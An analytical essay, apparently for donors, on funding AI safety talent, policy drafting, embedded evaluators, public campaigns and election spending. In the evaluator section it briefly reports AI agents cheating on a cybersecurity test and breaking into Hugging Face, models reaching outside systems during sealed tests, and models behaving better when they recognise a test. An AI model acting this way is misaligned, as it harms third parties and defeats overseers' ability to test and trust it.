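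Students take the longest to become useful, so programmes for them lose the most value when time is short. Suppose a donor can spend $1 million to reach 100 students, retrain 25 mid-career professionals or recruit two senior researchers. Ten of the students enter the field after five years, and five of the professionals enter after one year. The senior researchers start after six months, and each does as much as two ordinary researchers.

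| Researcher-years gained (invented, before salaries) | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mid-career professionals | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| Senior researchers | 6 | 18 | 58 |

The students are the best investment over 15 years but contribute nothing over five. CAIS's model gives a similar result. Because its student group included doctoral students, who would start research soon, the group ranked first among the student programmes when CAIS assumed that research was very urgent and joint last when CAIS assumed the opposite. A donor who is unsure about timelines could fund some student programmes but favour students close to finishing their degrees.

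Automation is another reason to favour experience. According to the MATS interviews, AI is raising the standard for new researchers. If agents can run experiments for a few dollars an hour, a junior researcher who mainly runs experiments becomes less valuable, and someone who can choose good questions and spot a wrong answer becomes more valuable. Agents may also shorten training for a few juniors by letting them practise on many more projects, but they still need somebody to tell them which results are bad.

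Senior people are expensive to keep as well as to recruit. The Counterfactual puts the pay of most senior machine-learning researchers at companies building advanced AI at $500,000 to $1 million a year. To justify a salary of $750,000, a researcher has to do as much good as almost four researchers on $200,000. That is plausible for someone who supervises five junior researchers who would otherwise have no supervisor, but much less plausible for someone who works alone.

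## What does spending on policy research, standards and independent oversight buy?

A company's engineers can try out a published monitoring method within days, but several more people or institutions have to act on a proposed law before companies must obey it.

### From a grant to a rule

| Step | What a grant can pay for | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Analysts who study a risk and compare remedies | They never recommend a particular rule |
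| Draft | Lawyers and policy staff who write the text | Nobody writes it, or no agency could run it |
| Adoption | Briefings for officials or companies | Officials lose interest, or companies resist |
| Enforcement | Independent tests and expert advice | Companies withhold information or weaken the rule |

Many policy ideas are never developed beyond the research stage. *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) is a series of posts by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. He lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in enough detail to use. In 2020, for example, the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that AI companies promise to share most of the profits from transformative AI. The proposal included a payment scale but no clause that a company could put in its charter, and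 Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had written one since.

Drafting a bill exposes problems that researchers can skip in a paper. When Green-Lowe's group drafted one to regulate advanced AI, people kept asking which department would run the new office. Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, told the group that NIST was not a regulator and did not want the job, so the draft needed a new office in the Commerce Department.

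Even a finished policy proposal may not interest any government. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, points to two summits in the same series. Britain called its November 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. By early 2025 the French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Rules that companies set for themselves are also fragile. Dickens observes that companies that failed to meet their own safety requirements have removed those requirements.

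Suppose a line of research has an 80% chance of producing a sound proposal. If it does, there is a 25% chance that somebody drafts it as a rule, then a 10% chance that officials adopt the draft and a 50% chance that they enforce it. The chance of a working rule is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. Perfect research would raise this only to 1.25%, while doubling the chance of a draft would raise it to 2%. A donor should therefore look for the step with the most room to improve at a reasonable price, which may not be the step that existing grantees know how to do.

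### Have funders paid for the wrong step?

*AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps*, Dickens's September 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, identified 77 organisations. It found neglect mostly in turning policy ideas into legal text and explaining them to officials. According to its summary, such work receives less than 10% as much funding as all research.

That figure is weak. Rethink Priorities, which prepared the summary, describes it as a quick estimate, and Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the amounts. He had three months, no background in policy, and sometimes only an hour for a topic. Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad review, but he narrowed it to advocacy about existential risk and ways to make advanced AI good for animals. He excluded technical research from the start, partly because it already had more money, so his study cannot show that the next dollar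 is better spent on advocacy than on technical research.

Someone who had helped write AI legislation told Dickens that few others were doing this work and that more people should. Donors can also easily pay for it, because some law firms specialise in drafting legislation. But a neglected task may not need much money. If a thorough draft cost $500,000, forty of them would cost $20 million, or 2% of a $1 billion budget. Drafting is governance work, so a donor can accept this part of Dickens's finding without spending anything on campaigns.

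Green-Lowe estimated how many researchers and advocates work at American AI governance groups by sorting staff by job title, using the groups' websites and some LinkedIn pages. He found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. Dickens cites this count in support of his own view, so the two are not independent. Green-Lowe has not published his list of names, and a "policy analyst" may spend a lot of time briefing officials. To test the second objection, he assumed that researchers give a tenth of their time to advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which still left almost three researchers for each advocate.

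He argues that this ratio is backwards because research mostly helps by making advocates more effective. Suppose a researcher's work makes every advocate 1% more effective. With 56 advocates, that adds the equivalent of about half an advocate, so it would be better to hire another advocate. With 500, it adds the equivalent of five, so it would be better to hire the researcher. The argument is sound if research works only through advocates, but some research goes straight to companies or government staff.

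One commenter replied that a field should produce many more ideas than drafts, because a few policies do most of the good and some promising ones turn out to be harmful. He thought only four of the eleven orphaned policies were clearly good, though he called these quick judgements and was not a policy professional. Green-Lowe answered that he did not mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on them, since having an idea should be quick and writing a law is slow. That seems right, although researchers also need time to find out which ideas are harmful.

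Green-Lowe also had a personal stake. His group needed about $1.6 million a year, and it closed after most of the large AI safety funders turned it down. It had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. But it had hired too quickly, and two founding members left early, partly because of disagreements about strategy. Several people who knew the funders blamed the rejections more on those problems than on any dislike of advocacy. One group's failure to raise money is therefore poor evidence about how funders treat advocacy as a whole.

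Both counts date from 2025, and the field has changed since. For instance, Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Explaining AI risk to policymakers may also achieve less than it once did. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that they now have plenty of information, and that the safety movement lacks ways to make them treat the issue as a priority. If he is right, paying people to present research to Congress will achieve less than hoped unless voters or other interests also press Congress to act.

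### How outside evaluators got into AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company and see much of what its employees see. The idea went from research to practice in less than three years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Researchers publish a paper arguing that tests of finished models are not enough |
| January 2025 | METR makes a similar argument about dangers before release |
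| May 2026 | METR publishes a trial risk assessment of four AI companies |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to embed evaluators, and six companies sign a White House accord |
| October 2026 | Anthropic starts giving a METR team access similar to an employee's |
| November 2026 | OpenAI signs agreements with four assessors |

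Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release, but by then the company may have been using it internally for months, and it could already have done harm. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which testing the model alone does not cover. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception, has a stake in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

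Philanthropy deserves some of the credit. METR depends on donations, and its trial assessment showed that competing companies would let the same outsiders in. But the companies made their promises only after a series of alarming incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic's models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off.

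Suppose the incidents alone would have given a 60% chance that companies admitted outside evaluators in 2026, and the earlier work raised this to 80%. If that work cost $50 million, donors paid $250 million per expected adoption, because the work added only 20 percentage points to the chance of one. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a donor who credits the grants with the whole result would overestimate their value several times over.

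The money probably helped more by ensuring that a team was ready. Anthropic began giving METR's staff access within about five weeks of the promise. If a donor had waited for companies to ask for evaluators before funding any, there would have been nobody to send. This is a good reason to fund governance work before there is demand for it, even though much of it will go unused.

Adoption is also incomplete. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors, including METR and Apollo, but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord is easier to satisfy because it commits companies only to work with an independent auditor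 or evaluator.

### Paying for public information

Some governance spending produces facts that anyone can use. Coefficient's three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI will roughly triple the group's capacity, expanding its data and its tests of AI models and adding research on the economics of AI. The renewal is more than double what Coefficient gave over the previous four years, and it raises average annual support from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million.

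Companies have little reason to pay for public data on AI progress, such as Epoch's, because their competitors would benefit equally, so a donor who funds it is unlikely to displace commercial money. The benefit is hard to trace, since an official who reads a chart on AI progress rarely reports what it changed. One rough test is to compare the data's cost with the spending it could improve. Funders expect to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. If better forecasts made that money 1.3% more effective, the gain would be worth more than Epoch's grant for the year.

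The same facts also reach people who want to build AI faster. Dickens shares the worry that talk of AI's importance encourages them, and he would rather spend a dollar making governments willing to regulate than making them better informed. His worry applies less to Epoch than to a campaign, because investors already study AI progress closely. Legislators have fewer other sources of information about AI. In early 2025, Green-Lowe's group met a member of Congress who did not know that people can't simply look inside a language model and read how it works.

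Donors can also give through a government body such as the AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project already combines OpenAI's money with other contributions. Officials who choose the research are well placed to use the results, and a donor needs fewer grantmakers. However, a new government can change the institute's priorities, as the renamed summit showed, and a donor may have little say after handing over the money. Giving to the Alignment Project would also do little for standards or oversight, because it funds alignment research.

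### Who should pay the evaluators?

Demand for evaluators rose suddenly in autumn 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a few small groups, mostly nonprofits, that AI companies now want to rely on while the federal government leaves the industry to police itself. Because this demand rests on promises, it could fall just as quickly. If states required outside audits, evaluators could hire for the long term.

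The companies' arrangements vary by evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, but is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They also run a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

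Under the test of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it may still hesitate to publish a finding that would upset a business partner. A small nonprofit with one big customer would be in a worse position, because losing the contract could close it.

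According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free tokens. In *Why donate?*, METR says that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Donations can remove its financial dependence on the companies, since donors could pay for the tokens too, but METR would still need the companies to give it access to unreleased models.

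Developers should arguably pay for the checks, because they create the risk and can afford to. A donor who pays instead may also replace some of the money that Anthropic has already said it will spend. But a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can pick a lenient one.

The sums are small for a very large donor. If each of five companies had a team of ten evaluators who cost $750,000 each, the total would be $37.5 million a year. Finding 50 suitable people would be harder than paying them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that judging companies' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work at those companies, so METR has to compete with the companies on pay.

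A donor should fund research on better tests as well as people to run the current ones, because larger teams alone would not make the tests much more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

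It would be sensible for every developer to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to choose the evaluators, so that no company could reward a lenient evaluator with more work. But any company could stop paying unless the law required it to contribute. Until there is such a law, donors should pay for the work that a company has most reason to avoid, such as investigating its accidents and publishing the results. Companies can pay firms like Accenture for routine checks on whether staff follow procedures.

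Money cannot secure the cooperation this work needs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, CNBC reported. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or companies ignore their findings. If that happens, another $10 million for evaluators will do less good than the same money spent pressing for a law that guarantees access.

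## Can media and public campaigns turn concern about AI into political pressure?

Legislators have little reason to pass such a law unless voters press for it. Many Americans already distrust AI, so a public campaign mainly needs to get people to act on their concern.

### Agreement and priority

In a 2025 Gallup poll, about 80% of Americans chose keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, which 9% chose.

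Polls from spring 2026 found a similar mood. YouGov (2026) let people choose several words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the United States. Neither question covered what the government should do about AI or whether the issue would affect how people vote.

In March, the Yale Youth Poll showed 3,429 registered voters pairs of issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote (*What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI*, 2026). Voters chose the cost of living 84% of the time it appeared, healthcare 75% and AI 24%, which put AI third from the bottom.

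The 24% is the share of comparisons AI won, not the share of voters who care about it. An issue of middling importance would win half its comparisons, and someone who cares a lot about AI may still pick healthcare. A low rank also doesn't rule out government action, since China and the war in Ukraine each scored only 27%. But there is a large gap between voters' support for limits on AI and the priority they give it. In the same poll, 87% wanted humans to do all or most of the work in military combat decisions.

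These polls all came before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't show whether the summer's incidents made AI a bigger political issue. They also suggest that people worry more about other harms than about catastrophe. In the Yale Youth Poll, respondents were most concerned about misinformation and people thinking less for themselves. Voters under 35 worried less about superintelligence than voters as a whole.

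### What a dollar buys on YouTube

The most detailed attempt to price AI safety communication is a 2025 study by Marcus Abramovitch, who worked with Austin Chen of Manifund. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, measured channels in quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar:

views × video length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*f × *Q*ₘ ÷ cost

*Q*ₐ is the value of the audience, with a random person counted as 1. Most audiences score between 1 and 10, but an audience of only the US president could score a billion. *Q*f is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. *Q*ₘ runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how much the evaluator agrees with the message.

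Suppose a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it. That is about 33 minutes of viewing per dollar. An audience score of 4, a message half as good as Miles's and full agreement bring this to 66 adjusted minutes. Raising the audience score to 12 triples the result to about 200, even though the viewing time is the same.

| Use of $1 | Minutes | Adjusted for quality? |
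|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channel | 150–300 | Yes |
| Super Bowl advertisement | 24 | Yes |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 | No |
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | 8 | No |

The channels' lead over advertising comes partly from the weights. Miles's videos cost an estimated $1 million and produced about 31.6 million viewer minutes, or about 32 per dollar before weighting. That is about four times as many as a dollar of YouTube promotion buys, whereas the table suggests a gap of 20 to 40 times.

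Abramovitch set the weights by watching videos and talking to people. He asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they liked or watched, and everyone named Miles first, so he gave Miles's audience a score of 12. Rational Animations, which had the most views, got a 4. It ranked eighth even without the weights, because it had spent $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined.

Two estimates of one YouTube channel's cost-effectiveness differed by a factor of more than 20, though both people had access to the channel's data. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* gave the creator 18 adjusted minutes per dollar. In the comments, he corrected his viewing figures, counted only the weeks covered by his grant, and got 389. Abramovitch replied that unpaid work also has a cost and kept his higher estimate of that cost.

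The study measures average viewer minutes per dollar, as Abramovitch acknowledges, but a very large donor would be buying additional viewing, which may have a different price. If Rational Animations spent more than all the other channels combined, the total was less than $9 million. A $100 million programme would be over 11 times as large and would soon run out of proven creators. Funders already use the measure, however. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* cites about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to justify a three-month programme for 20 new creators, whose videos may do much worse than those of the established channels.

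Minutes watched also won't lead to a new law unless viewers remember the message, care about it more than other issues and do something that a legislator notices. The study's best evidence of impact concerns careers instead. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, and even if there were no others, the cost would be about $330,000 per person. YouTube may be a better investment as field-building than as advocacy.

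### *The AI Doc* and two famous predecessors

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a 2026 documentary by the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher. The Counterfactual called it the field's biggest media project and gave its total US takings as $713,480, but that was the running total after four days. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) records $1,271,825 over two weeks in 786 cinemas. At the ticket price The Counterfactual assumed, about 114,000 people saw the film, which is still a tiny audience for a national campaign.

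Streaming has probably reached more people. The film came out for home viewing on 14 April and was on Netflix by 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose founders appear in the film, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, but did not say how many had.

Netflix's charts put an upper limit on *The AI Doc*'s views for one week. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) lists a Tyler Perry comedy as the top English-language film of 14–20 September, with 9.7 million views (hours watched divided by running time), so *The AI Doc* had fewer. Documentaries can do well on Netflix. One about Boeing had 4.7 million views in a week of August, according to Channel Canada's *Netflix Top 10*, and TheWrap's *'The Crash' Erupts on Netflix With 27.6 Million Views* reports a much bigger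 hit in May. If *The AI Doc* matched the Boeing film for one week, it reached about 40 times its cinema audience.

The Counterfactual contrasts it with *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media that it says reached 100 million Netflix households. But the size of the audience does not prove that the film changed policy. The European Union was already preparing its Digital Services Act when the film came out. In the United States, the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal documents a year later, and nobody can separate the film's effect on Congress from the leak's.

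The other favourite example is *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched. Ronald Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. In 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. However, in the same diary entry he concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent. He had also disliked nuclear weapons for years before seeing the film, and the treaty depended on Mikhail Gorbachev too, who came to power in 1985. If the film did matter, it may have been more because of its effect on Reagan than its effect on the public.

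### How far can a campaign move people?

Experiments usually find that political messages change few minds. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people. The average advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points.

The effects also fade. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied the timing and amount of about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas, and telephoned roughly 1,000 voters a day to track the results. The television advertisements affected voting preferences strongly but briefly. Suppose a $10 million campaign reaches 10 million people and persuades 1% of them, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded. If four fifths of those people have returned to their old view a month later, each lasting change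 has cost $500.

Campaigns have more room to persuade people on unfamiliar questions. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. It did have effects in some primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. AI policy is probably closer to a ballot measure for now, since many voters don't know where their party stands. Persuasion will get harder as the parties take sides.

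News coverage may do more to change what people talk about than what they believe. This matters because AI's main weakness as a political issue is its low priority. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen topics in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, the stories generated extra Twitter posts on each broad topic equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. This is unusually good evidence that a few outlets can put a subject on the public agenda, though posting about an issue takes much less effort than basing a vote on it.

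Because researchers can't easily randomise protests, some use the weather to estimate their effects. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained on the day of the first big Tea Party rallies in 2009 with places where it didn't. Dry weather led to larger rallies and later to more Republican votes, with each extra protester adding well over one vote. Omar Wasow (2020) found that counties near nonviolent civil rights protests increased their Democratic share of the presidential vote by 1.6–2.5%. He also estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters 1.5–7.9% towards the Republicans.

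Both movements had many committed people and a party that could benefit from their votes. A donor can pay for buses, training and organisers, but money alone probably could not produce such a movement for AI safety.

### How a campaign could backfire

A campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and has the support of 45 Democrats and 15 Republicans. If a campaign wins over two more Democrats but ties the bill so closely to their party that five Republicans drop out, the bill falls to 57 votes and fails. Public support might still have risen, so the campaign would look successful in national polls.

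Advocates can answer that AI may become partisan anyway, because companies and politicians are already fighting over it. They can add that an early campaign could recruit supporters on both sides. The Counterfactual proposes a bipartisan coalition of parents, workers, privacy advocates, environmentalists and national security experts, each with its own complaint about AI. Such a coalition is the most promising way to raise AI's priority, because those complaints concern things people already care about.

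However, the coalition may win laws that do little about catastrophic risk. Parents might get limits on chatbots for children and environmentalists might get rules for data centres, without anyone getting independent inspection of the most capable models. Films have a similar problem. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, on RogerEbert.com, praises Roher's film for trying more to raise awareness and start conversations than to draw conclusions. That suits a documentary, but if a campaign frightens people without telling them what to ask for, legislators can pass whatever is easiest. A donor should therefore agree on a specific demand with the coalition before paying for advertising.

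Campaigns may also reduce experts' access to AI companies, which may be less willing to admit evaluators if the same donor pays for advertisements attacking them. Advocates would reply that companies open up only under outside pressure, as when they promised to do so after the summer's incidents. Some evidence also suggests that radical groups help moderate ones. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway, and support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no control group, and an evaluator that shared a donor with radical campaigners would find it harder to present itself as the moderate alternative.

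Finally, donors may regret messages they have paid for. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund had already paid him an earlier grant. The organisation that runs the fund also says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. By contrast, The Counterfactual wants each part of its coalition to be "furious". Anger probably gets more people to call Congress, so donors have to decide in advance how much of it to accept.

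A donor also has to consider what the media would cover without the money. Netflix released a 27-minute documentary about the Hugging Face hack within months of it, according to AceShowbiz's *Netflix Unveils Instadocs* (2026). Dramatic incidents attract commercial coverage, so donations will add more if they fund explanations of a proposed law, or coverage that continues after attention to an incident has faded.

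### A trial before a $100 million campaign

The Counterfactual argues that AI safety could quickly put billions into media and politics because those industries already exist. One commenter suggested starting more cautiously, by asking a funder for $1 million to run trials and returning six months later with a plan for $100 million.

The $1 million could pay for experiments that show different messages to randomly chosen people and survey them again weeks later. The best messages could then go into a regional trial. If $5 million of advertising went to media markets with 5% of the population, people there would see as much of it as in a $100 million national campaign. Spreading the $5 million across the whole country could make a good campaign look useless. As in the Texas study, the donor would choose the markets at random and compare them with similar ones.

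| What to measure | How | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Ask voters to choose between AI and other issues, as the Yale poll did | The gain disappears within eight weeks |
| Support for one law | Name the law and its likely cost | People want action, but not this law |
| Polarisation | Compare changes among Republicans and Democrats | Support rises in one party and falls in the other |
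| Action | Count calls and letters to members of Congress | Offices hear no more than in comparison areas |
| Access | Interview congressional staff and evaluators | Offices or companies cut off contact |

The surveys have to be large because the likely effects are small. To detect a rise from 24% to 26% reliably, researchers would need roughly 7,000 people in each group in a simple experiment, and more if they compare whole regions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 American adults the same core questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July. A trial with a much larger sample could reuse those questions to measure how much opinion moves without a campaign.

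Such a trial would be worth its cost even if it often gave the wrong answer. Suppose a $100 million campaign has a 20% chance of working and would be worth $500 million if it did. Funding it immediately would only break even on average. Suppose instead that the donor first spends $6 million on a trial that gives a positive result for 80% of campaigns that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't, and funds the campaign only if the result is positive. The donor then has a 16% chance of gaining $400 million from a campaign that works and a 16% chance of losing $100 million on one that doesn't. After subtracting the cost of the trial, the expected gain is $42 million.

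A six-month trial can't show that a campaign will change the law, because Congress may take years to vote and an incident could transform the debate in a week. But the donor could ask legislators' staff which issues their constituents have been raising, without mentioning the campaign. If staff in the areas where the ads ran don't mention AI more often than staff elsewhere, the donor should not pay for the national campaign.

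## What do lobbying and election spending achieve?

Even if voters start to care about AI, legislators still have to pass a law. Donors can pressure them by lobbying or by spending on their elections, but US tax law bars most charitable money from elections.

### Which money can do what

| Type of organisation | Lobbying | Election advertising | Tax deduction for donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, usually funded by one family or company | A heavy tax in effect rules it out | Banned | Yes |
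| Public charity, with broader support | Limited | Banned | Yes |
| Donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity | Counts towards that charity's limit | Banned | Yes |
| Social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed if it is not the main activity | No |
| Super PAC, a political committee | Not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | No |

The ban on election advertising also covers indirect spending, so a foundation cannot give a social welfare organisation money to help a candidate.

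The rules on lobbying are looser than those on election spending. Lobbying means urging legislators, or asking the public to urge them, to support or oppose particular legislation. Balanced research on a bill does not count as lobbying, so the rules do not affect most governance work. A private foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying.

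Public charities can choose a lobbying limit based on their size, which rises to $1 million a year for a charity that spends $17 million or more. A donor who wanted to fund $100 million of lobbying a year would need either 100 charities of that size, with combined budgets of at least $1.7 billion, or a single social welfare organisation.

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces this to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. Super PACs must name their donors, but social welfare organisations generally don't have to do so publicly.

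Political donations also cost the donor more because they aren't tax-deductible. If a deduction saves the donor 35 cents per dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs $650,000, while the same gift to a super PAC costs the full $1 million. The political gift has to do about 54% more good to be equally worthwhile. The donor also has to decide early, because money already in a foundation or donor-advised fund cannot be withdrawn for election spending.

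These rules exclude much of the new AI wealth from election spending. The OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic employees' pledges, with the company's match, come to about $290 billion of the roughly $480 billion that might reach charity. If the employees' share goes to charities, none of that $290 billion could pay for election advertising. The Counterfactual's essay on how to spend the OpenAI Foundation's money includes a proposal to fund super PACs, without noting that the foundation cannot legally do so.

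### Who spent what in 2026

Two networks dominated federal election spending on AI. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. It supports Democrats through one affiliate, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Public First wants stricter rules and also has a super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Its parent, Public First Action, is a social welfare organisation.

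| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money promised or raised, by its own account | $140M committed | Over $80M raised by 30 June |
| Money in federal filings | $75.5M raised by its lead committee to 31 March | No public filing for most of it |
| Total midterm spending | At least $54M | $63M, by its own account |
| Election advertising in filings | $18.8M by Think Big alone | $26.4M by its two super PACs |

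The commitments and midterm totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First's fundraising total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* collects the federal filings. Public First says it spent about $37 million more than its super PACs spent on advertising. Staff, public education and gifts to other committees may explain the gap, but outsiders cannot check most of it.

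The filings do not support The Counterfactual's description of Leading the Future as "OpenAI's super PAC". By March, the group's largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, with $12.5 million each. OpenAI itself was not on Transformer's list of top donors. The company still has close ties to the group, since its head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it.

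The Counterfactual is right, however, that Anthropic's money could not be used in the midterms. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and again in July. According to Anthropic (2026), neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election. By the end of September, Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its super PACs, well under the $60 million or more it had raised from other donors by June. The restriction matters less than it seems because Anthropic's money can pay for public education, leaving more of the other donors' money for elections.

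Most of those other donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out the irony of a group demanding transparency from AI companies while hiding its own funders. Leading the Future faces a different complaint. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* objects that Think Big and American Mission each reported paying nearly all their money to a single new company, which conceals how they spent it.

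Meta concentrated on state races. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a Californian committee (Freeman, 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). The two committees returned $25 million in July and August (The Daily Beast, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*), leaving $40 million. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* shows that another Meta committee has received $2.8 million and spent half of it.

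Spending on AI lobbying is harder to count because companies report one total for all their federal lobbying. Meta, for example, lists AI as one subject alongside privacy, competition and children's safety. The Counterfactual says the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000. The true ratio for AI lobbying is probably much smaller than the 340 to one these figures imply, though still very large.

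### Did the money win elections?

At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won their seats, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future often chose safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better. If its candidates had an average 85% chance of winning without help, about 41 would have won anyway.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's main AI safety law, ran with $15 million of support from Public First's Democratic arm. Other groups brought his total support to $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI rules.

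Leading the Future can claim to have beaten Bores, but Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. The attacks may even have helped Bores at first. He was not close to being the front-runner when they began (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Public First counts 10 wins in 17 races, but its super PACs spent 57% of their advertising money on this one defeat.

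Money is more likely to have changed the result of Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. She won narrowly, with $1.6 million of support from Public First. The advertisements could have decided the race by shifting the vote a point or two, but nobody can tell whether they did.

By November both networks had mostly stopped spending on contested races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that $50.7 million went to primaries and only 5% of direct spending went to contested general elections. Groups linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Her loss is weak evidence that voters punished her for the support, because Democrats won across the country. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes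 several winning Democrats who campaigned against data centres, a more familiar grievance than catastrophic risk.

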